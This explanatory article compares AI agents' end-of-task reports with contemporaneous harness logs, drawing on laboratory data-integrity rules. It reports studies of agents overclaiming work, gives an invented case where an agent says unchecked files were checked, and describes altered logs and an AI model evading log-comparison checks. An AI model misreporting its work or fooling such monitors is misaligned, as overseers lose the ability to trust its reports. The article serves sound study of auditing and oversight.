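# Contemporaneous records and after-the-fact reconstruction in AI agents' task reports

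## Two ways an agent's task report comes to be written

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action, sometimes hundreds of times. Software developers use agents to edit files, run tests and fix bugs. When the agent stops, it writes the user a final report on what it did.

People rely heavily on an agent's task report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand off a task and return to a report without having followed the steps in between. It also describes agents that continue a job in a new session and depend on records of what an earlier session did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers described their oversight as spot checks and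 heuristic judgement rather than full review.

There are two ways to produce an account of an agent's work. Ordinary software can write an entry each time the agent acts, which creates a contemporaneous record. Or the agent can write a reconstruction after the work is over, using whatever history it still has. Final reports are normally reconstructions. A reconstruction can be completely accurate, but there are more ways for it to be wrong. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they sampled.

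### The loop behind both accounts

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The model only takes in and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it input, carries out the actions specified in its output and can keep logs. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the instructions, the available tools and the user's request. The model then outputs either an action for the harness to carry out, such as running the command `ls` to list the files in a folder, or a message to the user.

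If the model requests an action (a tool call), the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no further request. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message is a very short final report, and it also signals the harness to end the turn and return control to the user. The loop Bolin describes has no step that checks the message against the files on disk.

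The word "agent" often refers to both the harness and the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the two working together. They need separate names when the question is about records, because the harness writes the log and the model writes the report.

The report also depends on how much text the model can read. Codex sends the accumulated history with every request, so the server does not need to keep anything from the previous one, and the model writes its closing message from the text it has been sent. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one call, counting both what it reads and what it writes. When a long task fills the window, the harness performs compaction, which replaces part of the history with a shorter version so that the agent can continue. The model may therefore still have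 every tool call in its context when it reports on a short task, but only a summary of the first few hours when it reports on a long one.

### What a run leaves behind

The action log is the time-ordered record of tool calls and their results, which the harness writes as they occur. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the agent does not compose the log, so a researcher can use it to check what the agent later writes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service built around such a log. The log is append-only, meaning that software adds new entries at the end and does not change old ones. The harness writes events to it throughout the run. Because the log is stored outside the harness, a replacement can read it and resume from the last event if the harness crashes.

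The agent may not have this log in its context window when it writes the report. Compaction removes messages from the window, and Anthropic notes that they can then be recovered only if something has stored them. In Anthropic's service, the model can fetch parts of the stored log, such as the events leading up to a particular action. An agent that can do this could look up what happened at each stage before reporting on it, though it might not. If the harness stores nothing, the agent has no log to consult.

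Many agents also keep work notes, which the model itself writes to a file during the task. For long-running scientific work, Anthropic recommends a progress file that the agent updates continuously, and likens it to lab notes. A good one might track the current status, completed tasks, and failed approaches, with the reasons they failed. Anthropic considers the record of failures the most important part, because without it a later session will repeat the same failed approaches.

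Work notes don't fit neatly into either route. The model writes them, as it writes the report, but it does so during the work. A note such as "switched to the second solver" is a contemporaneous record if the model writes it straight after switching. If the model fills in six steps at the end of the evening, those entries are a reconstruction, even though they are in the same file and look the same as the other notes.

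The final report is much shorter than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions by real developers. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving out most actions is reasonable, since a report that covered them all would be as long as the log. The kinds of claims a report includes matter more. Of the claims they extracted, 62.7% were about actions ("edited the handler"), 5.3% were about things the agent had not done, and 32.0% were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass" or "the bug is fixed". Readers most need to check the outcome claims, which are also the hardest to confirm directly from an action log.

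Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the message "Your flight has been booked". The transcript, the complete record of the run, will contain that message, but the customer has a seat only if a reservation exists in the database. A careful reader of an agent's report may therefore have to check the transcript for what the agent did, and the files or the database for the result.

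### When, by whom, and from what

Any entry about an event has an event time, when the event happened, and an entry time, when someone or something wrote it down. OpenTelemetry's *Logs Data Model*, a specification for software logs, has separate fields for a closely related pair. One field holds the time the event occurred, by the clock at its source, and the other holds the time the collecting system observed it. Under the specification, the two values are normally equal when the same software produces both the event and the log record. The event time field is optional because the source's time may be unknown.

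An action log usually records each event almost as soon as it happens. An agent can write its final report hours after the events it describes, and the report often omits both when they happened and when it was written. An agent writes a plan before doing the work, so a reader who mistakes "then run the tests" for a record will believe the agent ran tests that it may never have run.

Laboratories under regulatory inspection have long followed a standard for such entries called ALCOA+. *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), from the British medicines regulator MHRA, sets out the standard, under which data should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The plus sign stands for complete, consistent, enduring and available.

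Unlike a closing summary, an action log is contemporaneous, which means that whoever makes an entry makes it at the time of the activity. The standard rightly lists "accurate" as a separate requirement, because an entry made on time can still be wrong.

It helps to ask separately when an entry was written, who or what wrote it, and what the writer could see. People tend to conflate these questions because they assume that whoever did the work recorded it on the spot with everything in view. In laboratories, MHRA accepts that a second person may keep the record when writing would compromise the activity, such as when an operator has to stay sterile. The second person must write during the task, and the record should identify both people. A harness plays roughly the same role for a model. It records actions that the model chose, and its entries are still contemporaneous even though the model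 didn't write them.

When a report is written is separate from what its writer could see. A harness has the exact command and output immediately, but it does not judge whether a converted file is any good. The model can interpret the output, but only the part in its context window. So a late account is not always worse. A report the agent writes at the end with the complete log open could well be better than a note it made on the spot after misreading an error message.

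Delay does harm mainly because, before the agent writes an entry, compaction may remove the relevant output from its context window or later work may change the files the entry describes. Yang and colleagues had to allow for this when they judged agents' claims. They counted a later check for or against a claim only if it concerned the same target under the same conditions and in the same state, taking any intervening changes into account.

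### An invented example: twelve files

In a hypothetical example, an agent must convert 12 files and check each one. The harness logs every tool call.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21:00 | The agent starts work. |
| 21:15 | The agent repairs the header of file 3. |
| 21:40 | The agent saves the converted files 1–7. |
| 21:50 | The agent checks those seven files. |
| 22:05 | A kill signal stops the command for files 8–12. The command has printed "file 8 ok, file 9 ok" and saved nothing. |
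| 22:30 | Compaction shortens the history. The shorter version lists files 1–9 as done. |
| 23:10 | The agent saves the converted files 10–12. |
| 23:30 | The agent writes its final report. |

In the report, the agent says it converted and checked all 12 files, repaired the header of file 3, and took about 40 minutes. In fact, the converted versions of files 8 and 9 are missing, files 10–12 were converted but not checked, and the run took two and a half hours.

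The statement about the header is correct, although it is a reconstruction. The event happened at 21:15, and the agent added the statement to the report at 23:30.

The 22:05 log entry for files 8 and 9 is contemporaneous and accurately reproduces what the command printed. Someone who skimmed it for the word "ok" would wrongly conclude that both files were complete, because the entry also shows that the command died before it finished. The compacted history, written 25 minutes later, makes this mistake and lists both files as completed. By 23:30 the model has that history in its context window instead of the original output. It could accurately repeat "files 1–9 done" from the history and still be wrong, unless it checked the log or listed the contents of the output folder.

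Lost history cannot explain the claim to have checked files 10–12. The agent saved those files at 23:10, after compaction, so its full record of them was still in the context window. That record included the save but no check.

Comparing the report with the log shows both errors but not how either arose. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use the term "overclaim" for a final response that reports work the agent's transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. Their test requires no inference about intent. By that test, the agent overclaims about converting files 8 and 9 and about checking files 8–12. The 40-minute figure is an error about time, which can be corrected from the log's first and last entries.

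## How regulated laboratories record at the time and mark late entries

A developer who comes back to an agent's report has much the same problem as a medicines inspector, who reaches a laboratory or factory after the work is over. By then the samples may be gone and the company may have sold the batch, so the inspector has to judge from the records whether staff did the work properly. Regulators therefore have detailed rules on when people must record their work. They give less guidance on late entries and leave much of that to each site's own procedures.

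### What US law requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct of a nonclinical laboratory study* (21 CFR 58.130(e)) sets the recording rules for laboratory studies that test a product's safety before people take it. Staff must record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day they write it, and sign or initial it. Anyone who later changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. Data from automated systems need not be in ink, but the laboratory must still identify whoever is responsible for entering them, and changes must leave the original visible.

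"Directly" rules out an intermediate note, and "promptly" limits the delay without setting a number of minutes. The dating requirement matters most for late entries because it makes no exception for them. An analyst who writes up Wednesday's weighing on Thursday must date the entry Thursday. The date beside the signature therefore shows when the entry was made, and the time of the event has to be recorded elsewhere in the entry.

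Drug manufacturers work under a stricter rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 211.100(b), *Written procedures; deviations*), staff must follow written production procedures, the work must be "documented at the time of performance", and any departure from the procedures must be recorded and justified. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites 211.160(a) for the same requirement in laboratory controls. A section on medical gases that took effect in December 2025, also titled *Written procedures; deviations*, repeats the "time of performance" wording.

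Rules in other industries show how much the wording matters. *Time for making entries*, a rule on tax-free alcohol in the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires operators to record each operation on the same day. An operator could comply by writing up the whole day from memory at five o'clock, which a rule requiring entries "at the time of performance" would not allow. The Code also requires farms that grow certain produce to create records when someone performs or observes an activity. Those records must include the date and time of the activity, and the person who performed it must date and sign them.

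*Invisible Ink in GLP and GCP Research* (Colgin, 2018), the text of a talk to quality-assurance specialists, argues against reading the looser wording for safety studies as permission to treat early data as provisional, as some people have done. Colgin finds no regulatory basis for calling anything "draft data" in safety studies or clinical trials, and proposes holding both to the same data-integrity requirements as manufacturing. The text of 58.130(e) supports Colgin's reading for safety studies, since it covers all data generated during the study and makes no exception for drafts.

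### What "contemporaneous" means

The word "contemporaneous" comes from ALCOA, the original acronym behind ALCOA+, and does not appear in 58.130(e) or 211.100(b). FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) ties each letter of the acronym to duties that manufacturers already had under existing regulations. It explains "contemporaneously recorded" as "at the time of performance" and cites 211.100(b) and 211.160(a).

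MHRA uses the acronym ALCOA rather than ALCOA+ and explains that its expectations are the same under either. The four attributes added in ALCOA+ are only for emphasis.

The fullest definition is in *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which national inspectorates coordinate their work. Under this guidance, evidence of actions, events and decisions should be "recorded as they take place". For a decision, the record should also show why someone made it and what influenced them at that time. For example, a record that a technician stopped a machine at 14:10 is incomplete if it omits the pressure reading that prompted the decision.

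WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) gives the example of weighing a sample. The person doing it should record the weight, date, time, their name and the number of the balance "at that time and not before or at a later stage". The words "not before" rule out filling in a form ahead of the work.

These guidelines don't have the force of law. PIC/S describes its guide as neither mandatory nor legally enforceable, and FDA's guidance is non-binding except where it cites a regulation. FDA cites regulations on this point, so it writes that manufacturers "must" document or save data at the time of performance. For British safety studies, a September 2021 advisory document from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) takes precedence over MHRA's guide, according to MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018), a web page the agency has since updated. MHRA's *Updated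 data integrity requirements for GLP Monitoring Programme members* (2021) notes that the agency led the work on the OECD document.

### Scrap paper and unsaved data

FDA does not allow laboratory staff to record data on paper that they will discard after copying the data into a permanent notebook. If an analyst reads 98.2 from an instrument, writes it on a paper towel, copies it into the notebook as 99.2 and throws the towel away, the notebook looks in order and nobody can discover the mistake.

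PIC/S also wants sites to prohibit scraps of paper and other temporary records. It is concerned that data can be lost when someone copies it to the official form, and that nobody has a duty to keep the scrap, even though it is the original record. If an analyst has already used a scrap, it is sensible to keep it and attach it to the notebook.

MHRA asks organisations to keep records where the work happens, so that people do not need informal notes. PIC/S tells inspectors to check that forms are available where staff use them, and recommends laying out each form in the order of the task. WHO wants computer systems to prompt staff for each entry at the right step.

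Results can also go unrecorded on a computer. MHRA explains that a system might not store an operation permanently until the user presses a save button. Until then, the audit trail, a secure, time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted a record, captures no username, date or time. An analyst could type a result, see that it fails, replace it and press save, and the audit trail would contain only the second number. MHRA therefore advises designers to keep the time before saving short and to avoid combining several operations into one transaction. It also wants systems to require a save to permanent memory before they prompt the user to make changes.

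FDA gives the example of chromatography, a method that separates a mixture to measure its contents. An analyst typically runs a set of samples through the instrument, one injection at a time. FDA expects the laboratory to save the data after each injection or processing step rather than wait until the end of the set. The laboratory should also save data from aborted and incomplete injections, and investigate and justify those injections.

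The FDA accepts software that saves automatically after each entry, and compares this to writing on a paper record in indelible ink. It suggests combining such software with a procedure that requires people to enter data immediately. The procedure is needed because automatic saving only records when someone types the data, so an analyst could still remember ten readings and type them in together.

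### Why the time of writing matters

The simplest reason for these rules is that people forget. An analyst who weighs twenty samples and waits until evening to record the weights could swap two of them, and nothing on the page would show the error.

What people learn after an event also affects what they write about it. Suppose a technician extends a mixing step because the liquid looks cloudy, and the batch later passes its tests. If the technician writes down the reason that evening, "to ensure full dissolution" may feel like an accurate memory, even though the thought at the time was closer to "this looks wrong". Under the PIC/S definition, a record should show what influenced the decision at that time, which is the part hindsight can most easily distort.

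Someone who fills in an entry late often also knows what value was expected. According to FDAnews' *Good Documentation*, a trade press article, the most common fraudulent entries are guessed or false values within a process's normal range. These are hard to catch because they look like genuine values.

Someone who waits until the end of a series to record results can leave out the bad ones. FDA requires laboratories to keep all the data, including obvious errors and failing results. If an analyst reprocesses a chromatogram, the laboratory must keep every result. A laboratory can invalidate a result if it documents a scientific justification, but it must keep the original in the record.

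Rules about notebooks and forms serve the same purpose. FDA recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages because a missing page is easy to notice. PIC/S warns that someone with a spare blank form could rewrite a page that contains an unwanted value. It also tells inspectors to check that staff sign and date key entries as they make them. A single signature at the bottom of a page doesn't show when the analyst wrote each line.

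### How to write a late entry

People still miss entries sometimes. Neither FDA's guidance nor WHO's guideline uses the term "late entry", though WHO asks for a procedure covering omissions. MHRA asks each organisation for a procedure covering errors and omissions found during data review. That procedure should keep the original record visible and make any correction or clarification traceable. Each site therefore sets its own format for late entries, although most parts of the format have some basis in the regulations or guidelines.

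WHO gives an example of a gap that a late entry can fill. An analyst weighs a sample but doesn't write the date on the worksheet, although the balance's printout and logbook both show it. WHO suggests scoring the lapse on severity, frequency and ease of detection. The severity is low because the date is recorded elsewhere, the lapse doesn't happen regularly, and a reviewer could easily spot it, so the overall risk is low. The risk would be higher without the printout.

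WHO's example does not extend to what the analyst should then write. Suppose she notices the blank field the following afternoon. A suitable entry might be:

> Late entry, written 5 March 2026, 14:40. I weighed sample B17 on 4 March 2026 at 10:05. Date and time taken from the printout of balance 3, attached. I left the field blank because an alarm called me away. J. Marsh

To keep the original sequence intact, the analyst writes the missing date as a late entry in the next free space rather than in the blank field, and adds a dated note beside the blank that points to the entry. This placement is site practice, but it fits the guidelines. PIC/S gives chronological order as an example of consistency, and it expects staff to cross out, date and sign unused fields, so the blank may no longer be free.

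Labeling the entry with the words "late entry" is also site practice. With the label, a reader can notice the delay without comparing two dates.

A late entry should give both the time of writing and the time of the event. Section 58.130(e) requires the date of writing, and PIC/S expects a record to show when someone performed the task. Here the event time comes from the printout. If she had no printout, "between 10:00 and 11:00, from memory" would be much better than a plausible guess at the exact minute.

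The person who did the work should normally write and sign a late entry. If a colleague has to write and sign it instead, the entry should name both people. This would not count as using a scribe, which is the guidelines' term for a second person who may write for an operator during the task.

**A late entry should include a reason.** US regulations require a reason for changing an existing entry, but it is debatable whether filling a gap counts as a change. In manufacturing, Section 211.100(b) is a firmer basis for requiring a reason. If the written procedure called for the date to be recorded at the time of weighing, leaving it out was a deviation, and the site has to record and justify it.

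The most helpful detail in a late entry, for a reviewer, is its source. PIC/S tells inspectors to look for evidence behind changes to critical data, and the same test makes sense for late additions. If the source is a balance printout, the reviewer can compare the entry with it, and if the source is memory, the reviewer at least knows that there is nothing to compare the entry with.

A second person should then review the entry, and the site should find out why the analyst didn't make it on time. WHO wants sites to identify the cause even when the risk is low. In this case, the alarm may fully explain the delay. If five analysts leave the same field blank in a month, the form is probably badly designed.

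The analyst broke the rule on timing, but she has not misled anyone about when she wrote the entry. FDAnews is stricter and uses "falsification" for any failure to complete a document as the information comes in, which is too strong for an entry like this one.

### Corrections, copies and false dates

Late entries are easy to confuse with several other kinds of entry that also involve a gap between when an event happens and when it is recorded.

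| Kind of entry | What the writer does | How regulators treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry | Adds something missing, with the true date of writing | A lapse in timing, which the site can document and explain |
| Correction | Changes something already written | Acceptable if the original stays readable |
| Transcription | Copies an existing record to another place | Acceptable if the site keeps the original and checks the copy |
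| Backdating | Writes now and gives an earlier date of writing | A false record |
| Pre-dating | Writes the entry before the event | Not a record of the event |

PIC/S expects anyone correcting a paper record to draw a single line through the old value, initial and date the change, and give the reason where appropriate. It does not accept correction fluid or overwriting. In electronic systems, the audit trail should preserve the same information. A correction made hours or years after the original entry is not a late entry, because the original was recorded on time.

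Transcribing a record adds no information about the event, but it creates a chance to copy a number wrongly. MHRA wants a second person or a validated system to verify manual transcriptions. When someone types data from paper into a computer, WHO asks sites to keep the paper as the original. The paper-towel method is therefore weak mainly because people throw the towel away.

Backdating can be hard to recognise as dishonest, because everything else in the entry may be true. Suppose the analyst in the example had filled in the blank on 5 March and put "4 March" beside her initials. The weight and the date of the weighing would be right, and only the date of writing would be false. But a reviewer would treat the entry as an on-the-spot observation and would have no reason to ask for the printout. The false date would also hide that she had a day in which she could have seen later results. Backdating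 breaks the requirement in 58.130(e) to date an entry on the day of entry.

Pre-dating often starts as a way to save time. A technician who has to check a refrigerator at 9:00, 12:00 and 15:00 might write "4 °C" three times at 9:00, expecting the temperature to stay the same. The last two entries are predictions, even if they turn out to be correct. They would look the same if the refrigerator had failed at noon.

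When a scribe records work for an operator, the operator should countersign the record wherever possible. MHRA accepts that the operator will sign after the work is done. The countersignature should carry its own date because it confirms a record that someone else made at the time.

### What inspectors have found

The FDA reported in 2018 that its inspectors were increasingly finding data-integrity violations in drug manufacturing. It had responded with warning letters, import alerts (which can keep a company's products out of the country) and consent decrees (court-approved settlements). *Data Integrity* (Brennan, 2018), a news report on MHRA's guidance, describes similar findings in British statements of non-compliance, including attempts to discard or re-enter data on computer systems.

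FDA has also sent warning letters to laboratories that ran samples unofficially before the official test. Before testing a batch, a laboratory checks that its instrument is working, normally with a standard solution of known content. Some laboratories ran the actual sample during this check or in a trial run, so staff could see whether the batch was likely to pass. FDA prohibits sampling and testing to get a desired result, which it calls "testing into compliance". It also prohibits using trial runs to disguise this practice.

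These cases show that recording a result on time isn't enough. The analyst might record the official test the moment it finishes, with the correct value and date, and the record would still mislead anyone who didn't know about the earlier run. FDA addresses this by requiring the record to include all of the data, and it says a laboratory that needs a real sample for an instrument check should take it from a different batch.

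Under the US statute that FDA quotes, a drug counts as adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it don't conform to good manufacturing practice. That practice includes documenting work on time, so late records can make a drug count as adulterated even when nobody has found anything wrong with the drug itself.

A manufacturer that suspects falsification must investigate it fully, whatever the person's intent, and work out the effect on patients, the product and the reliability of other data. Investigating regardless of intent makes sense because if a technician guessed a temperature, the company doesn't know the real one, whether the technician was lazy or hiding a fault. To fix the problem, FDA suggests bringing in an outside auditor and moving those responsible away from work where they could influence drug data.

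### What a prompt entry cannot guarantee

MHRA cautions that data integrity controls do not necessarily guarantee data quality. For example, an analyst can read a badly calibrated balance and immediately write down the wrong weight. The entry would be attributable, legible, contemporaneous and original, and every later check against it would repeat the error. PIC/S therefore connects accuracy to calibration, maintenance and training as well as to record-keeping.

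Observations that depend on judgement are even harder to check later. To test for contamination, an analyst may count the colonies of microbes on a plate. A second person who reviews the paperwork a week later can check the arithmetic, but not the count if the plate is gone. MHRA asks laboratories to consider a second check at the time, or another way to capture the result. PIC/S suggests photographing the plate. Someone can then recount the colonies later, and the recount could well be more accurate than the first entry, even though the analyst made that entry on time.

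Companies often send each other summary reports of test data. PIC/S advises against relying on these alone, because even honest summaries usually leave out critical supporting data, so the recipient cannot review the originals. It asks an authorised person at the original site to sign a declaration that the summary is authentic and accurate. It also expects the recipient to evaluate the supplier's quality system before accepting the summary, and to audit an outside supplier on site where the risk justifies it.

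## Logging each action as the agent takes it

An agent's harness can log each action automatically as it happens, because the agent's tool calls already pass through it. Laboratories have to train people to write things down at the time, and then check that they do. The usefulness of the harness's log depends largely on the order in which the harness records a call, runs it and returns the result to the model.

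### One tool call from start to finish

In the invented example of the twelve files, the agent checks its first seven converted files at 21:50. A careful harness would handle that call as follows:

1. The model outputs a request to run a checking script on files 1–7.
2. The harness writes the request to the log, with the time and an identifier for the call.
3. The harness runs the script.
4. When the script ends, the harness writes its output, its exit code and the end time.
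5. The harness returns the output to the model.

An exit code is a number that a program gives when it ends. Zero normally means success, and any other number means failure. The log would then contain two entries:

```
{"call": "c-118", "event": "request", "time": "21:50:02", "tool": "shell", "command": "python check.py out/1-7"}
{"call": "c-118", "event": "result", "time": "21:50:41", "exit_code": 0, "output": "7 files checked, 0 errors"}
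```

The shared identifier, c-118, connects the result to the request even if the agent has several commands running at once. Each entry takes one line, so the harness can add new entries without changing old ones. If a crash cuts the last line short, the earlier lines are still readable. The times come from the computer's clock, which may be wrong.

The harness writes each result to the log before returning it to the model, so the model cannot act on output that isn't in the log. If the harness returned the result first, the write could then fail, and the agent could report a result that nobody else can find.

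### Why the request comes first

A simpler harness could write a single entry when each command finishes. But if the harness crashed while a command was deleting old files, the log would have no entry for that command, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the agent never ran it.

If the harness logs the request first, a crash leaves more to go on:

| When the harness crashes | What the log contains | State of the action |
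|---|---|---|
| Before it writes the request | Nothing | Never started |
| After the request, before the command starts | Request only | Never started |
| While the command is running | Request only | Possibly half done |
| After the command ends, before it writes the result | Request only | Finished |
| After it writes the result | Request and result | Finished, though the model may not have seen the output |

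However quickly the harness writes, it can always crash between an action and its log entry. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls this gap "the interval that cannot be closed". If the log shows a request with no result, the command may have run fully, partly or not at all, so a reader shouldn't count it as either a success or a failure.

Jarmak recommends recording an identifier for the operation along with the intention to carry it out, and reusing that identifier for any retry. If an agent was booking a flight, the airline's system could recognise the identifier and return the existing booking instead of making a second one. If the outside system can't do that, someone has to find out what happened before trying again. For a command that writes files, this may only require checking the output folder.

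The request also has to reach the disk before the command starts. Software often holds new text in memory before saving it, and a crash in that interval would erase the text. MHRA warns of a similar risk with unsaved laboratory results.

### How current tools keep records

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a transcript of each session to disk. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it writes this file asynchronously, so the transcript may lag behind the conversation in memory. The lag is usually harmless, but a crash could lose the latest messages, which an investigator would most want to see. Claude Code also deletes sessions after 30 days by default, so checking an older report requires a saved copy.

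Users who want their own log can add hooks, which are commands or other handlers that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. One type runs before a tool call, another after a call succeeds, and a third after a call fails. A team that logs only from the hook for successful calls would have no record in that log of the calls that failed.

A hook can also change a tool's input before the tool runs. If one hook logs the input and another rewrites it, the logged command is the one the model generated, which may differ from the one that ran, so both versions are worth recording.

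Logging hooks can fail too. According to Anthropic, if a hook crashes or returns an ordinary error, the action normally goes ahead. A full disk could stop the log while the agent keeps working. Users can set a hook so that its failure blocks the action instead. Blocking is probably worth the interruption for an agent that makes payments, but not for one that reformats files.

Many companies collect agent records as traces, which are linked records of the operations in a run. Each operation in a trace is a span, with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry publishes shared names for the spans and fields used in generative AI, including a span for running a tool, so that one viewer can display records from different agents. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) surveyed the documentation of commercial tracing products and found that they have largely converged on these names. The names are still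 changing, and TrueFoundry, a vendor, notes that the conventions remain at the "Development" stage.

A trace may leave out what the agent did. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the messages sent to and from the model opt-in, including tool calls and their results. By default, a trace could show that the model produced 180 tokens (pieces of text) but not which command it asked for. A tracing system that writes each span only when the operation ends also has the weakness of the single-entry log, because a crash partway through would leave no record of that operation.

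Claude Code can export its events, including permission decisions, through OpenTelemetry. Soldani explains in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) that every event raised while the software processes a prompt carries that prompt's identifier, so a reader can gather everything that followed from one instruction.

### Three possible writers

A contemporaneous record can come from the harness, from work notes the model keeps, or from the logs that outside systems often keep.

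| Writer | What it can record | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Requests, outputs, exit codes and times | Reasons, and effects outside its own tool calls |
| Model, in work notes | Reasons, expectations and judgements about results | Anything the model omits or misreads |
| Outside system, such as a mail server | The effects that reached it | Reasons, and everything that happened elsewhere |

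Work notes are most useful for recording decisions. A harness log shows that an agent switched to a second solver, but it usually can't show why. PIC/S expects the record of a decision to include what influenced it at the time, and in an agent's run the model is often the only possible source of that information.

After a decision or a surprising result, the model should write a note before its next action and include the identifier of the relevant tool call. After checking the first seven files, it might write: "c-118: all seven pass. File 3 had a damaged header, so look for the same fault in 8–12." Writing the note takes a few seconds, and the information in it would be hard to recover later from the log alone.

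It is better for an agent to add new notes than to rewrite old ones. Agents often keep a status page, and each update replaces the previous version. Jarmak recommends keeping an unchanging source record and deriving shorter notes from it, because nobody can restore an observation after a rewrite has removed the only copy. An agent can therefore keep its status page and its running notes in separate files. Claude Code also provides a scratchpad folder, but it is meant for temporary files, so it is a poor place for notes that someone will need next month.

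Since writing to a file is normally a tool call, the harness logs each note with a time the model did not choose. If six notes about a whole evening's work are all logged at 23:25, a reader can see that the model wrote them at the end.

The harness log proves that the model wrote a note, but not that the note is true. Readers are bad at keeping these apart. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave records of agent runs to three AI models and asked each to name the fault the agent was working on, quote its evidence and label where each quotation came from. The models named the fault correctly in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words.

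An outside system is useful because it can record an effect whether or not the agent's harness did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm's agent emails a document. The agent's log lists a permission. An authorisation server's log shows that a person approved that permission at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway's log shows that the email was delivered at 10:02:15. All three logs have the same recipient and attachment fingerprint. Together, they are much stronger evidence than the agent's log alone, because three separate systems would have to be wrong in the same way.

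### Where prompt logging still fails

Some output disappears before the harness can log it. To save space in the context window, an agent might run `run-tests | tail -5`, which keeps only the last five lines of the test output. Under common shell settings, the exit code comes from `tail`, which succeeds even when the tests fail, so the harness would log an exit code of zero for a failing test suite. Harnesses that shorten long outputs before showing them to the model should save the full version first.

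The harness may also log a result for a background job that has only started. Claude Code, for example, can launch a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task, in the background. The tool call immediately returns the status "async_launched" and the location of a separate output file. A reader who mistakes that entry for a completed job will be wrong if the subagent later fails.

Even when the main agent waits for a subagent to finish, its record of the subagent's work can contain little detail. The entry for the call contains the subagent's final text, such as "Found 12 endpoints...", and a count of its tool calls. That text is the subagent's closing report, so the contemporaneous entry contains an after-the-fact reconstruction. Checking it requires a record of the subagent's own tool calls. Claude Code also runs users' hooks inside subagents and identifies which agent made each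 call, so a single log can cover both agents.

Sometimes the harness leaves an event out of the record. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, as released. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected them and prompted it for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this or one other reason affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The omission hid what the model had tried to do, but no changes to the files, since the rejected calls never ran. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

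Logs can also have gaps because of what they are set up to capture. NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system for recording agent runs, captured every expected call to a model and every expected call through MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools. It still scored only 0.652 out of 1 for completeness over ten test scenarios because it did not yet capture some other types of event. Similarly, when an agent runs a script that edits forty files and contacts a server, the log may contain only the command that ran the script.

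People can also mistake what a program prints for what it saves, as with files 8 and 9 in the twelve-file example. Recording after each command which files had changed, with their sizes or fingerprints, would have made the mistake much easier to spot.

### An intact log may be incomplete

Many proposals for trustworthy logs focus on preventing changes. In a hash chain, each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one, so a reader who has a trusted copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. A digital signature shows that the holder of the signing key approved the entries.

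These methods protect a log's integrity, meaning that its entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them, but not its completeness, meaning that everything that happened has an entry. Zhao explains the difference with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether every email was approved. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would be valid in either case.

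If the agent and its operators might omit actions but never invent them, and the log of approvals is complete, then one recorded email with no logged approval is enough to refute the claim that a person approved every email. Confirming the claim is much harder because it requires an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved email.

In another part of Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that wasn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao rightly leaves the question open until another record shows who sent it, since a missing entry is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish what the agent did.

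Dai and colleagues tested the same weakness on a real coding harness, aider. They added a hash chain and altered the harness to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed as valid in all 28 runs. Signatures have the same limit because, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges, someone who holds the key can sign a false record.

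The researchers added a second log outside the harness. It recorded the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. Software then compared the two logs to find events missing from the harness's record and entries in that record that matched no event in the second log. The comparison caught all 28 false records. In a harder test, with the rules fixed before the runs began, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The best AI reader in the study, given only the harness's record, detected only about half of the alterations it was shown.

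These are strong results, although the tasks lasted no more than seven minutes and involved only five harnesses. The second log is also incomplete. It has only the exit code for a run's last tool output, because that output never goes back to the model. When another AI model tried to get past the checks by reusing genuine sentences from the record, all 35 attempts succeeded. After the researchers added one line of code, the next 50 attempts failed, but the stricter check wrongly flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

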